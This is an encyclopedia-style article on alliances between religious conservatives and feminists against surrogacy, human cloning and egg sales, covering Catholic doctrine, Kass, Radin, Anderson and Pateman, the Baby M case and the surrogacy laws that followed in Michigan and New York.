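# Alliances of religious conservatives and feminists against surrogacy, human cloning and egg sales

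## The bans, the allies and their different reasons

Since the 1980s, religious conservatives in North America and Europe have campaigned on the same side as some feminists and other progressives against surrogacy, human cloning and the sale of women's eggs. The two camps disagree about abortion, and usually about marriage and sex as well, but they have backed the same bills and sometimes signed the same statements, while giving different reasons. Some of their campaigns ended in bans, while others failed or split over questions that had at first looked like details. The question of how long such alliances can last arose again in 2025, when religious conservatives and progressives began campaigning together against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

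### What the practices involve

In surrogacy, a woman bears a child to hand over to others. In the traditional form, a doctor inseminates her with the intended father's sperm, so she is the child's genetic mother. In the gestational form, a clinic makes an embryo from other people's egg and sperm by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and transfers it to her uterus. Surrogacy is commercial if she is paid more than her expenses and altruistic if she is not.

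Egg provision means supplying eggs for another person's fertility treatment or for research. The woman injects hormones for about ten days to ripen many eggs at once, and a doctor then collects them with a needle, usually while she is sedated. The best-known danger is ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, in which the ovaries swell and fluid leaks into the abdomen. Severe cases need hospital treatment.

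Human cloning also depends on women's eggs. A scientist removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from an existing animal or person. The resulting embryo is a genetic copy of that animal or person. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) reports that the scientists who produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult, transferred 277 nuclei, implanted 29 embryos and got one live lamb. Reproductive cloning is meant to lead to a birth, while in research cloning the embryo stays in the laboratory and is used for work such as deriving stem cells.

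### Four kinds of law

The mildest legal measure is to make surrogacy contracts unenforceable, so that people may still sign them but no court will compel a surrogate to hand over the child. Baughman's *In Search of Common Ground* recounts that in the Baby M case, the New Jersey Supreme Court held a paid surrogacy contract void because it conflicted with the state's law and public policy.

A ban on payment goes further by making the sale an offence, though the practice stays lawful as a gift. Krawiec (2009), a law professor, puts such rules in a separate category from bans on things that society considers harmful. Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004, for example, forbids paying a surrogate or an egg provider but allows unpaid arrangements.

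A criminal ban prohibits the practice whether or not anyone pays. The same Canadian statute makes it a crime to create a human clone, for birth or for research. Legislators who choose a criminal ban also have to decide whom to punish. This matters a good deal to feminists, who tend to want penalties for brokers and clinics but not for the surrogate.

Finally, a legislature can impose a moratorium, a halt that expires on a date or when stated conditions are met. In 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel that advised President Clinton, asked Congress to prohibit attempts to create a child by cloning, with a clause ending the ban after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Kass wanted a permanent ban. He objected that the Commission had called cloning unacceptable "at this time" because the technique was unsafe, which would leave no agreed objection once it became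 safe. His complaint applies to moratoriums generally, because people who object to a risk can accept an expiry date, but people who think the act is wrong in itself cannot.

### Who the allies are

The Catholic Church is the largest and most consistent opponent of all these practices and has an official doctrine on them. American anti-abortion groups, Catholic and evangelical, became involved mainly because cloning research and much IVF destroy embryos. Other opponents include conservative intellectuals such as Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, and organisations such as the Center for Bioethics and Culture Network, which Jennifer Lahl has directed.

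Radical feminists see reproductive technology as a way for men to control women's bodies. Socialist feminists also object on grounds of class. In the year of the Baby M trial, the American socialist magazine Against the Current (1987) reported a suggestion from within the surrogacy industry that Third World women might be paid a tenth of the American fee. It also repeated the writer Katha Pollitt's warning that husbands might push their wives into surrogacy to pay the family's debts. Women's health advocates focus on the hormones and surgery that egg retrieval requires. Critics of biotechnology worry about patents on human embryos and about companies that would sell parents a choice of their children's traits.

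The feminists in these alliances are a minority within feminism. Gilroy's *"Wombs for Rent" or Bodily Autonomy* (2022) describes campaigns such as Stop Surrogacy Now and the Feminist International Network of Resistance to Reproductive and Genetic Engineering as far less popular than mainstream feminism. Gilroy argues that mainstream American feminists split over Baby M and then largely dropped the subject. A feminist who opposes surrogacy therefore usually speaks for herself or a small group, unlike a bishop, who speaks for his institution.

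### The religious and conservative argument

The Catholic case comes from the *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (1987), usually called *Donum Vitae*, issued by the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, signed it as head of the Congregation, and Pope John Paul II approved it. Its argument rests on the premises that a human being has the rights of a person from conception, above all the right to life, and that a child should be conceived through sexual intercourse between husband and wife, each of whom may become a parent only through the other.

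If the embryo is a person, research that destroys it wrongs a person, and no medical benefit can make up for that. The parents cannot consent for it either, because its life is not theirs to dispose of. If spouses may become parents only through each other, then donor sperm, donor eggs and surrogacy all bring an outsider into the marriage. The Congregation adds that a child is a gift to which nobody has a right, and that conception in a laboratory gives doctors and biologists a power over the child's origin that is incompatible with the child's equal dignity. It therefore rejects IVF even when a married couple uses its own egg and sperm and no embryo dies. It rejects cloning because it would produce a human being with no connection to sexuality.

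The Congregation's objection to surrogacy has very little to do with money. It defines a surrogate mother by her pledge to surrender the child after birth and does not mention a fee. In its view, surrogacy is harmful because it divides genetic parenthood, pregnancy and upbringing among different people, whether or not the surrogate is paid. It says the law must prohibit surrogate motherhood and embryo banks, must punish deliberate harm to embryos, and may not legalise the donation of eggs or sperm between people who are not married to each other. The Congregation also connects its position to its opposition to abortion, arguing that legal approval of the new techniques would widen a breach that legal abortion had already opened. By this argument, the politics of any pro-choice ally are among the causes of the problem.

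Kass reaches similar conclusions without Church doctrine. He published the first version of his essay in the *New Republic* in June 1997, a few months after the news of Dolly. He begins with the disgust most people felt at the idea of cloning a human being. He grants that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he writes that people do not doubt their horror at incest or cannibalism just because they cannot fully justify it. In such cases, he argues, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", and the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss it. However, many people once felt the same disgust at interracial marriage, and Kass offers no test for telling wise disgust from prejudice.

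Kass also gives reasons. An attempt to clone a person would be a dangerous experiment on a child who could not agree to it. The child would be the twin of his or her own parent and would carry "a genotype that has already lived", and everyone would watch to see whether the copy matched the original. He argues that cloning would also turn begetting into making. Parents who conceive a child accept whoever arrives, whereas the maker of a product designs it and stands above it. Kass calls this despotism, even when the parents are kind.

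Late in his argument, he says that commerce would make an existing wrong worse. He predicts the "rental of surrogate-womb services" and a trade in eggs and embryos at prices that vary with the merits of the donor. A socialist feminist could have made the same objection, but she would be unlikely to accept his earlier claim that feminism and the gay rights movement were among the influences that made cloning thinkable, because they encouraged people to treat the difference between the sexes as a cultural construction.

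### The feminist argument against markets

Margaret Jane Radin's *Market-Inalienability* (1987) supplied much of the vocabulary on the other side. She calls a thing market-inalienable if people may give it away but may not sell it. She distinguishes fungible property, which money can replace without loss, from what is bound up with a particular person. Her example is an economic analysis by the jurist Richard Posner, who explained the prohibition of rape partly as a protection of property rights in women's persons. Radin accepts that an economist may reach the right verdict on rape, but she objects to describing a woman's bodily integrity as an object she owns. That description implies that a woman could in principle lose it, take its value in money and be the same person as before, which Radin thinks misrepresents what a person is.

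Radin argues that people understand themselves partly through the terms in which their society discusses them, so a society that discusses every human attribute as a possible sale ends up with a poorer idea of a good human life. She concludes that some things should stay out of the market, for the sake of people who would never sell them as well as those who might. She adds a qualification that has no counterpart in Catholic teaching. In a world of unequal power, it may sometimes be better to commodify a thing incompletely than not at all, because a woman who needs the money can be worse off under a ban, even one that would be easy to justify in an ideal society. The argument does not depend on anything special about motherhood, and in *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, Radin (2017) extends it to the fine print that companies use to make customers waive their legal rights.

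The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied this kind of reasoning to paid surrogacy in "Is Women's Labor a Commodity?" (1990). To treat something as a commodity, she argues, is to let market norms govern how people make it, exchange it and use it. In her view, parents hold their rights over a child in trust, for the child's benefit, but a woman who gives up those rights for a fee and the buyers who pay her both treat them as property. The contract also wrongs the woman, because it obliges her to suppress the relationship with the future child that ordinarily grows during pregnancy. *Contract pregnancy ethics and moral issues*, a 2010 post on the medical blog KevinMD, summarises this as making her a mere "home" or "environment" for someone else's baby. Anderson concluded that courts should refuse to enforce such contracts and that the state should penalise those who broker them.

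The political theorist Carole Pateman, in *The Sexual Contract* (1988), objects to the surrogacy contract itself more than to the payment. She argues that nobody can detach a bodily capacity from the person who has it, so a surrogate cannot sell only a service, as defenders of surrogacy claim. Whoever buys the use of her body in pregnancy acquires a right of command over her for as long as the pregnancy lasts. Her free agreement does not remove this subordination, since the agreement creates it. Because the buyer is typically a man who wants a genetic child of his own, Pateman sees the contract as a modern version of the old power of husbands over wives.

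Both camps can argue that these practices turn a human being into a thing. This human dignity argument holds that it is wrong to use a human being merely as a means, even if everyone involved consents. The Congregation writes that a human being "cannot be reduced in worth to a pure and simple instrument". It is mainly concerned with the embryo and the child, while Radin and Pateman are concerned with the woman. Anderson is concerned with both, which makes her the easiest of the feminist authors for a conservative to cite.

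### The objection from women's choice

Many feminists reject all of this. In *Issues in Political Theory*, McKinnon reports the legal scholar Carmel Shalev's argument that a state demeans women when it refuses to recognise surrogacy contracts, because it fails to take them seriously as independent agents. Feminists had told legislators for decades to leave decisions about pregnancy to the pregnant woman. Gilroy notes a related unease among some feminists during the Baby M case, when their colleagues defended the birth mother on the ground that motherhood is sacred, an idea long used against women.

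One answer is to question the woman's choice to become a surrogate. According to McKinnon's summary, Anderson holds that surrogates are often "self-effacing" and wrongly expect a pregnancy to cure their feelings of inadequacy, so that motives formed under patriarchy lead them to sign. This argument is risky for a feminist because much the same could be true of women who become nurses or full-time mothers. And if the state may discount a woman's decision to carry a child for others because her motives are suspect, opponents of abortion can ask it to discount other decisions about pregnancy for the same reason.

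Radin's answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on any particular woman's state of mind. Every ban on a sale reduces freedom if freedom means only the ability to trade whatever one likes. But if freedom also includes the chance to develop as a person, it depends on social conditions that a ban can protect. Somebody has to decide which conditions count, however, and a Catholic legislator would decide differently from Radin. In *Markets in Women's Reproductive Labor*, Debra Satz uses the term "asymmetry thesis" for the widespread belief that paying for pregnancy is worse than paying for other kinds of work. She defends this belief by appealing to inequality between men and women, so her defence would weaken in a more equal society.

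The Congregation does not need such an answer, because it holds that some acts are wrong no matter who agrees to them, and it never made women's autonomy its starting point.

Critics also divided over whether they objected to commodification or to exploitation, and this mattered a great deal in practice. Phillips (2017) discusses the distinction, which the philosopher Vida Panitch draws. Critics of exploitation say that surrogates get a bad deal under pressure, and a legislature can meet that complaint with higher fees, independent lawyers and medical protections. These measures don't satisfy critics of commodification, who object to the sale itself. A feminist who objects only to exploitation therefore has reason to leave an alliance seeking a ban once someone offers her a well-regulated market.

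### Four test cases

The Congregation rejects surrogacy even when a woman carries a child for her infertile sister without pay, and it wants the law to prohibit this. It would object even if the embryo came from the sister's own egg and her husband's sperm, because the couple would still have used IVF and because it holds that a child has a right to be carried in the womb by his or her own parents. Radin's scheme points toward allowing the arrangement, since market-inalienability rules out sales but not gifts. Anderson's objections are much weaker without a fee or a broker, and Pateman's depend on whether the sisters sign a binding agreement.

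Some radical feminists, though, side with the Vatican in opposing unpaid surrogacy too. Raymond (1990), in *Reproductive Gifts and Gift Giving*, argues that the language of gifts makes unpaid surrogacy seem more moral than it is and softens the image of the paid kind. She describes "A Special Lady", an educational video by the surrogacy broker Noel Keane that many high-school girls saw, which presented surrogates as acting mainly for the joy of helping the childless. She worries that people have always expected women to give themselves, and that a family can put pressure on a woman that a paying stranger could not. People who want all surrogacy banned, paid or unpaid, call themselves abolitionists, and they include both religious conservatives and feminists. A bill against payment can attract nearly everyone in both camps, but one that also stops a woman from carrying a child for her sister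 unpaid loses the feminists who objected only to the sale.

The Congregation sees a cloned embryo that no one will ever implant as a person whom scientists create in order to destroy. Kass finds creating embryos purely for experiments repugnant, worse than the "mere" destruction of early life, but he sees no additional objection in principle when the embryo is a clone. He opposes research cloning out of prudence, to "build a fence around the law", because nobody could keep track of frozen cloned embryos or be sure that none reached a uterus. He tells scientists who reject such caution that research may proceed only after an absolute and effective ban on implantation. In his later testimony to Congress, *Preventing a Brave New World*, he endorsed a bill against both kinds of cloning and warned that once laboratories produced cloned embryos, "the eugenic revolution will have begun".

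Most feminists do not think that an early embryo is a person, and research cloning involves neither a pregnancy nor a child, so their objections concern how it is done and commercialized. The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics* (2002) reported that progressives who supported a ban feared a market in eggs that would tempt women into hormone treatment and surgery, and that patents on cloned embryos had shocked them. These objections are serious but conditional. If scientists found a way to do the work without women's eggs, and the law refused the patents, most of the progressive case for a ban would disappear, while the Catholic case would not change. The two camps can therefore vote together on research cloning only while the facts about eggs and patents stay the same, so the progressives naturally prefer a moratorium.

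Religious conservatives and feminists come closest to agreeing when eggs are bought for research, though their reasons differ. The woman takes a medical risk for money, with no benefit to her own health, and in cloning work an embryo dies at the end. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith would object just as strongly if the woman gave the eggs away, whereas a health advocate might accept unpaid donation with honest information about the risks. If the research studied the eggs themselves and never produced an embryo, little in *Donum Vitae* would count against it, but the feminist objections to payment and surgery would still apply.

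Religious and feminist arguments both count against buying eggs for fertility treatment, but the two sides' politics differ. The Congregation forbids donor eggs, paid or unpaid, and donor sperm. Under the commodification argument, buying eggs for fertility treatment looks, if anything, worse than buying them for research, because buyers choose providers by looks and education and pay accordingly. But the buyers are intended mothers and sometimes gay couples, and few progressives want to campaign against either. Gilroy argues that surrogacy has already set feminists against LGBTQ activists, and she finds that feminists have given little attention to other forms of assisted reproduction. Health advocates who condemn payment for research eggs but say nothing about payment for fertility eggs need to explain why, since the injections and retrieval are the same and pose the same risk to the woman's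 ovaries.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of agreement in a 1995 *Harvard Law Review* article, "Incompletely Theorized Agreements". He argued that people who would never agree on first principles can often agree on a particular result or a modest rule and leave their reasons unstated. He gives the example of protecting endangered species, which some people support out of duty to nature and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein considered this a strength of legal systems because it lets people with different beliefs live under the same law and spares the losers in a case from hearing that their deepest convictions are mistaken.

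A cardinal and a socialist feminist can both vote for the rule "No one may pay a surrogate" without asking why the other supports it. But their agreement covers only the cases in which their different reasons lead to the same answer. When the question is whether a woman may carry a child for her sister without pay, or what may be done with an embryo in a laboratory, they have to go back to their reasons, on which they never agreed. On Sunstein's account, then, the text of the bill matters more to such an alliance than goodwill between its members.

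*Frenemies* (2018), by the sociologist Nancy Whittier, examines the relationships between American feminists and conservatives in campaigns against pornography, child sexual abuse and violence against women from the 1980s onward. She found that they mostly did not form coalitions in the ordinary sense. The two movements ran largely separate campaigns against pornography, and conservatives took up feminist language about harm to women while keeping their own goals. Other feminists still treated the anti-pornography feminists as allies of the right, which damaged the anti-pornography feminists' standing. The Violence Against Women Act of 1994 went more smoothly, because feminists could support it as a measure for women's equality and conservatives as a measure against crime. Sunstein explains how such groups can agree on a text, while Whittier adds how the agreement harms them and asks which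 side's understanding of the problem officials will carry into the law.

Her findings are a reason to distinguish several things that newspapers tend to lump together as "strange bedfellows". In a joint campaign, people who disagree on other issues share an organisation, a platform or a signed text. In one small example, the conservative Kass and Daniel Callahan, a founder of modern bioethics who supported legal abortion, co-wrote an article on human cloning for the *New Republic* (Kass and Callahan 2001). In a parallel campaign, groups work separately for the same vote, with or without private coordination. In January 2002 sixty-seven prominent progressives issued their own statement supporting a ban on cloning human embryos, a ban that social conservatives were already promoting. *The Nation* observed at the time that neither group was entirely comfortable with the other.

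The loosest form of alliance is quoting someone without their consent. The Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning* cited the liberal constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe among those who had spoken out against human cloning in the 1970s. Tribe had second thoughts, which he explained in the *New York Times* in December 1997. Borrowed vocabulary is harder to identify. A law article against surrogacy by Allen, which the Christian Legal Society hosts on its website, has a section on the "inalienability of the womb". The phrase is close to Radin's term, but lawyers spoke of inalienable rights long before Radin. The article also thanks the Catholic legal philosopher Robert P. George and Jennifer Lahl.

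Open cooperation carries the most personal risk. Around 2006 Lahl interviewed two pro-choice scholars who had opposed research cloning alongside conservatives, the historian Tina Stevens and the sociologist Diane Beeson. Stevens recalled that journalists could not believe she was "really" pro-choice and suspected her of fronting for the religious right. Beeson knew that some of her new acquaintances thought they were using her to promote their own agenda, but she enjoyed their company anyway. She said other feminists agreed with her about the dangers but would not say so in public because they feared for their reputations, careers or organisations' funding.

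## Baby M and the first alliance against paid surrogacy, 1984–1993

The first of these campaigns began with a custody dispute in New Jersey. In February 1985 Mary Beth Whitehead, a homemaker with two children, signed a contract with William Stern, a biochemist, to act as a traditional surrogate. She agreed to conceive a child by insemination with his sperm, carry it to term, hand it over and give up her parental rights so that Stern's wife Elizabeth, a paediatrician, could adopt it. Stern agreed to pay $10,000 to Whitehead when she delivered the child and $7,500 to the Infertility Center of New York, Noel Keane's agency, whose advertisements had brought them together.

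The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Matter of Baby M* (1988) describes two couples who thought they were doing good. Elizabeth Stern feared that pregnancy would worsen her multiple sclerosis. William Stern had lost most of his family in the Holocaust and badly wanted a genetic child. Whitehead wanted to help a childless couple, and her family needed the money.

Whitehead gave birth on March 27, 1986, and let the Sterns take the baby three days later. The next day she went to their house and told them she could not live without her daughter. The Sterns feared that she would kill herself, so they let her take the baby for a week, but she did not bring the child back. According to Rutgers Law School, which holds the trial judge's papers, the Sterns went to court on May 5. When police came to enforce the custody order, someone passed the baby through a window to Whitehead's husband, Richard, and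 the family fled to Florida. In telephone calls that Stern recorded, Whitehead threatened to kill herself and the child. Florida police took the baby by force at the end of July.

Judge Harvey Sorkow, who called the child "Baby M" to protect her identity, heard the case over 32 days in early 1987. On March 31 he held that the contract was valid and that he would enforce it if doing so served the child's best interests, and he found that it did. He ended Whitehead's parental rights and immediately allowed Elizabeth Stern to adopt the child. He reasoned that New Jersey's adoption laws did not apply because the legislators who passed them had not been thinking of surrogacy.

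### How feminists came to support Whitehead

Many feminists were undecided at first. *Two Faces of Motherhood*, a feminist journalist's report from the courthouse in On the Issues Magazine, describes most feminists as publicly "understanding" both women. Scott (2009), a Columbia law professor, writes in the history *Surrogacy and the Politics of Commodification* that members of the National Organization for Women (NOW) in New Jersey split over the case.

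The evidence at trial changed many minds. The Sterns' lawyers called experts to testify that Whitehead was a poor mother. One of them diagnosed a narcissistic personality disorder, partly because she dyed her hair, and criticised her for offering the baby a stuffed panda instead of pots and pans. Feminists who had seen this treatment in ordinary custody cases thought it showed contempt for a woman without money or a degree. On the last day of testimony, Scott reports, 124 prominent women issued a statement that supported Whitehead's right to keep her child and condemned surrogacy.

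Phyllis Chesler, a psychologist who had published a book on custody battles in 1986, organised demonstrations outside the courthouse. In *Feminist Backlash is Finally Building Against Surrogacy*, Chesler (2022) recalls seeing the case from the beginning as another custody battle between wealthy and poor people. She also worked with Whitehead's lawyer, Harold Cassidy.

Feminists who came to the case through custody law were defending a particular mother's bond with her baby, which conservatives could also defend. Against the Current pointed out that *National Review*, the main conservative magazine in the United States, had taken Whitehead's side because it saw the bond between mother and child as the bedrock of every society. Cassidy later became a prominent anti-abortion litigator and argued in those cases too that the law should protect a mother's relationship with her child.

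### Separate briefs and separate witnesses

When Whitehead appealed, dozens of organisations and individuals filed briefs. The published opinion lists them all and is the best surviving record of who signed briefs together.

Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends filed one brief with more than twenty feminists, including Betty Friedan, Gloria Steinem, Chesler, Janice Raymond and Gena Corea, the author of *The Mother Machine*, a critique of reproductive technology. Rifkin was an activist known for opposing genetic engineering, and he later organised the progressive petition against cloning. The New Jersey Catholic Conference and the Catholic League for Religious and Civil Rights each filed a brief. Concerned Women for America, Eagle Forum and the Family Research Council filed another together. No church body signed the same brief as a well-known feminist.

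Rifkin launched the National Coalition Against Surrogacy in Washington on August 31, 1987, two weeks before the appeal hearing. The Los Angeles Times' *Surrogate Mothers* describes Whitehead at the launch holding the hand of Patricia Foster, another surrogate, who was in tears. Elizabeth Kane, who had handed over a son seven years earlier, sent a statement regretting that she had exchanged her children's brother for a $10,000 cheque. Rifkin wanted a national ban and predicted that Congress would pass one within two years. His foundation would pay for a network of lawyers to represent, for free, surrogates who wanted to keep their babies or get them back.

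*Pushing For A Ban* (1987), an article in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, described the Coalition as a group that included surrogate mothers, feminists and critics of biotechnology. Its description of the membership did not mention churches. The article also quoted Rifkin's description of surrogacy as a "modified form of slavery".

Three days after the launch, the allies appeared before the same committee in Pittsburgh. The Pennsylvania House Judiciary Committee's *House Judiciary Committee Public Hearing* (1987) records a debate on two bills, one to ban surrogacy and one to permit it under a judge's supervision. The chairman, William DeWeese, asked Keane whether anything besides the Vatican explained legislators' support for a ban. Keane said he thought most of the opposition was religious.

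Corea testified for the Coalition. DeWeese asked whether she favoured choice on abortion, and she said she did. She called payment the greatest evil in surrogacy and said the Coalition had come together to stop it. Unpaid surrogacy also troubled her, but she doubted that a law was the right way to deal with it.

Howard Fetterhoff testified later for the Pennsylvania Catholic Conference. He supported the ban, though he thought the bill needed some refining, and he rejected the other bill because no regulation could make the practice acceptable to the Church. Unlike Corea, he objected that surrogacy brings a third person into a marriage, but much of the rest of his testimony resembled hers. He said that surrogacy treated children as goods paid for on delivery, that it used women's wombs commercially and that poor women would be the most likely to sign. He also said that the contract would bind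 a surrogate more tightly than her marriage, since she could divorce her husband but could not change her mind about the baby.

Robert Reber, who had sponsored the bill to permit surrogacy, told Corea that having a judge review each contract would have prevented every abuse she had described. She answered that screening by psychologists would not help, because using women as breeders was exploitative in itself. Fetterhoff agreed with her on this point, and Reber's safeguards could not meet their objection.

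That October, Corea, Kane and Henry Hyde all testified in Congress against commercial surrogacy on the same day. Hyde was the Illinois Republican after whom the ban on federal funding for most abortions was named.

The documents show a joint campaign by Rifkin's foundation and a group of feminists, and a parallel campaign by Catholic and conservative organisations. Scott writes of a coalition between religious groups and feminists, but her evidence is mostly separate briefs, letters and memoranda. Chesler says that her 1988 book on the case covered its "across-the-aisle activism", so some people in the two campaigns probably knew one another. They could still keep their organisations' names apart, which made it harder for opponents to call the feminists a front for the Church.

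### FINRRAGE

Corea also helped found a group with much broader aims than the Coalition. Feminists from several countries started it in 1984 as a network on the new reproductive technologies, at a women's congress in Groningen in the Netherlands. The following year they renamed it the Feminist International Network of Resistance to Reproductive and Genetic Engineering, or FINRRAGE. Raymond was another prominent member.

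FINRRAGE rejected surrogacy, IVF, sex selection, embryo transfer and genetic screening as parts of a single industry that used women's bodies as raw material. Its members argued that reforming one part would be useless because doctors and companies would combine the techniques.

Corea's testimony in Pittsburgh mostly listed such combinations. She said Foster's customer had ordered sperm sorted to produce a boy. Whitehead, who was under thirty and had no medical need for amniocentesis, had to undergo it as quality control. Alejandra Munoz, a 21-year-old Mexican woman, came to California believing that doctors would flush an embryo from her womb after a few weeks and transfer it to a relative's wife. After she became pregnant, the family told her this was impossible, and according to Munoz they mostly kept her indoors while the wife went about with a pillow under her clothes. They offered Munoz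 $1,500. A lawyer who took on her defence then decided to open his own surrogacy business. He told Corea he planned to offer IVF, sex selection and, eventually, cloning.

These were the worst cases Corea could find, and Reber had reason to say that a few dishonest people had caused much of the harm. Keane told the same committee that many of his surrogates carried a second child for the same family. But Corea was arguing about where the industry was heading, and companies did later combine IVF with surrogacy.

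FINRRAGE came closer to Vatican doctrine than most feminists did, since both opposed IVF even for a married couple using their own egg and sperm. But FINRRAGE had different reasons. It objected to the hormones, surgery and frequent failures that women had to endure, and to the power IVF gave doctors. Its members generally defended legal abortion. They also campaigned against population control, which they saw as part of the same system. At a conference in Comilla, Bangladesh, in 1989, they condemned governments and aid agencies that pressed contraceptives on poor women while clinics in rich countries sold fertility treatment.

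This position was consistent, but it limited FINRRAGE's potential allies. Infertile women wanted IVF, and liberal feminists did not want to tell them they were mistaken.

### The court's reasons

On February 3, 1988, the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously held that the contract was void, mainly because of the state's adoption laws, which Sorkow had ruled did not apply.

New Jersey made it a crime to pay for an adoption. The Sterns argued that the $10,000 was for Whitehead's services, and the contract left out Elizabeth Stern's name, presumably to avoid this law. Chief Justice Robert Wilentz concluded from the payment terms that the money was for an adoption, not for Whitehead's services. William Stern would have owed her nothing if she had miscarried before the fourth month and only $1,000 if the child had been stillborn, even though she would have done the same work. The contract also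 broke two other rules. A New Jersey court could end a mother's rights only if she had abandoned or seriously neglected her child, or had formally surrendered the child to an approved agency, and a mother who placed her child privately could change her mind.

The court also found the contract contrary to public policy. It reasoned that Whitehead had agreed before she conceived, when she could not have known how strongly she would feel about the child. After the birth, she was under pressure to comply because of the contract, the fee and the threat of a lawsuit. The agency's psychologist had warned that she might find it difficult to give up a baby, but the agency did not pass the warning on to her or the Sterns.

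Wilentz went further and called her consent "irrelevant". He compared the contract to work below the minimum wage or in unsafe conditions, which the law forbids even when the worker agrees. "There are, in a civilized society, some things that money cannot buy," he wrote. He cited Radin's article on market-inalienability to support the claim that the rich would use surrogacy at the expense of the poor.

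The ruling was much closer to the feminist argument against markets than to Catholic doctrine. The court agreed with Catholic doctrine that children should, where possible, grow up with both natural parents. But it did not object to artificial insemination or conception outside marriage. It found nothing unlawful in unpaid surrogacy, provided that the woman had made no binding promise to give up the child, and it left the legislature free to permit paid contracts. Chesler remembers the decision as a ban on surrogacy, which overstates it.

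Whitehead did not get her daughter back. Her lawyers had argued that she should have custody unless she was unfit, to discourage other buyers. The court refused to decide a child's custody on that basis and considered only where she would be better off. By then the girl had lived with the Sterns for a year and a half. Wilentz cited the Whiteheads' debts, Richard's alcoholism and evidence that Mary Beth would be too controlling, and he affirmed custody for Stern. But he thought the trial judge and some experts had treated Whitehead harshly, since nobody could expect a mother to give up a newborn without a struggle. He cancelled Elizabeth Stern's adoption, restored Whitehead as the legal mother and returned the case to the trial court to settle her visits. According to Rutgers Law School, the daughter, Melissa, began the process for Elizabeth Stern to adopt her when she turned eighteen.

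### The feminists who defended the contract

Scott writes that feminists presented a united front by the end of the trial, but according to The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, they split. Scott is mainly describing the organisations that lobbied and filed briefs. Writers and scholars disagreed more sharply after the decision.

Lori Andrews, a lawyer at the American Bar Foundation, made the main objection to feminist attacks on surrogacy in a 1988 article, "Surrogate Motherhood: The Challenge for Feminists". She argued that they relied on arguments feminists had spent years resisting elsewhere. Besides drawing a parallel with abortion, she warned that if pregnancy makes a woman's earlier decisions unreliable, an employer could use that against her too. Andrews thought women would lose more from a law that presumed them incapable of deciding than they would gain from its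 protection.

Carmel Shalev, an Israeli legal scholar, went further in *Birth Power* (1989). She argued that a woman's authority over her reproduction includes the power to decide, before conception, that someone else will raise the child, and that courts should enforce that decision as they would a man's. She also defended the fee. Husbands and the state had always treated childbearing as something women owed them without pay, and she thought payment recognised it as labour.

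Some women on the left objected for a different reason. The article in Against the Current argued that Elizabeth Stern was the expectant mother throughout the pregnancy because she was preparing for a child, and that Whitehead was not one while she intended to give the baby up. It also argued that denying Stern any claim to motherhood meant accepting the belief in biological destiny that had long justified confining women to the home.

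Some surrogates agreed with the defenders. Jan Sutton, a nurse who had carried children for two couples, told the Pennsylvania committee that Whitehead was an aberration and that surrogacy was pro-feminist. Chesler recalls liberal feminists warning her that if Whitehead could break her contract, nobody would trust a woman's word again.

The court's decision is easier to defend against Andrews than a criminal ban would be. A mother who places a child for adoption may change her mind after the birth, and few feminists regard that right as an insult to her competence. The same right is a reason not to enforce a surrogacy contract, but it does not justify punishing a woman who is content with the arrangement and wants to be paid. To justify that, a feminist has to argue that the sale itself harms the child or women generally, and this argument was the real disagreement among Andrews, Shalev and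 the Coalition.

### What became law

No state had a statute on surrogacy before 1987. Scott counts seventy bills in twenty-seven legislatures by December 1987, and by late 1988 six states had banned the contracts or declared them void. The alliance was not responsible for all of this. In some states, she finds, legislators acted on their own initiative with little sign of lobbying. Nebraska's legislature voted 41 to 1 to make the contracts void, apparently after minimal debate.

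Michigan, where Keane had his law office, passed the harshest law. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Connie Binsfeld, had joined the psychiatrist Judianne Densen-Gerber and the adoption activist Florence Fisher on one of the Baby M briefs. The Surrogate Parenting Act of 1988 voided every surrogacy contract and made paid surrogacy a crime. A broker who arranged a paid contract faced up to five years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The buyers and the surrogate faced up to a year in jail and a $10,000 fine. Penalising the surrogate went against the usual feminist position.

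The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the Michigan law on behalf of infertile couples and women willing to act as surrogates. In 1992 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the law, finding that Michigan had compelling interests in keeping children from becoming commodities, protecting their welfare and preventing the exploitation of women. Both wings of the alliance had used all three arguments. The judges did not need to consider the unity of marriage. The law did not punish ordinary unpaid arrangements.

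In early 1987 the New York legislature was considering a bill to enforce surrogacy contracts that met certain conditions. Religious organisations and women's groups opposed the bill so strongly that its sponsors withdrew it in June. Governor Mario Cuomo had asked his Task Force on Life and the Law, a panel that advised him on medical ethics, to study surrogacy. At its hearings in May 1987, the New York State Coalition on Women's Legislative Issues testified that the contracts "dehumanized women and commercialized reproduction" and that no woman could sign away her rights before birth, when she could not know how pregnancy would affect her. The coalition had also joined a brief in the Baby M case.

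According to Scott, the Task Force referred frequently to Baby M in its 1988 report, warned that surrogacy turned children into commodities and exploited poor women, and recommended a ban on paid surrogacy with criminal penalties for brokers. Cuomo, who also opposed surrogacy, introduced a bill along these lines in 1989. The bill stalled until 1992, when the state health department published a report on the surrogacy business in New York, with particular attention to Keane. Brokers in New York arranged about forty percent of the country's surrogacy contracts.

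Helene Weinstein, a pro-choice Democrat from Brooklyn, sponsored the bill in the Assembly. The Senate passed it by 59 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 104 to 39. The governor's file contains separate letters from the allies. John Kerry of the New York State Catholic Conference wrote that a child would grow up with the "horrifying realization" that his mother had conceived him to sell him. New York NOW warned of the erosion of women's parental, reproductive and privacy rights. The state's Division for Women said surrogacy reinforced the notion of women and children as chattels. The New York Civil Liberties Union also supported the bill, although the ACLU was fighting Michigan's law in court at the time.

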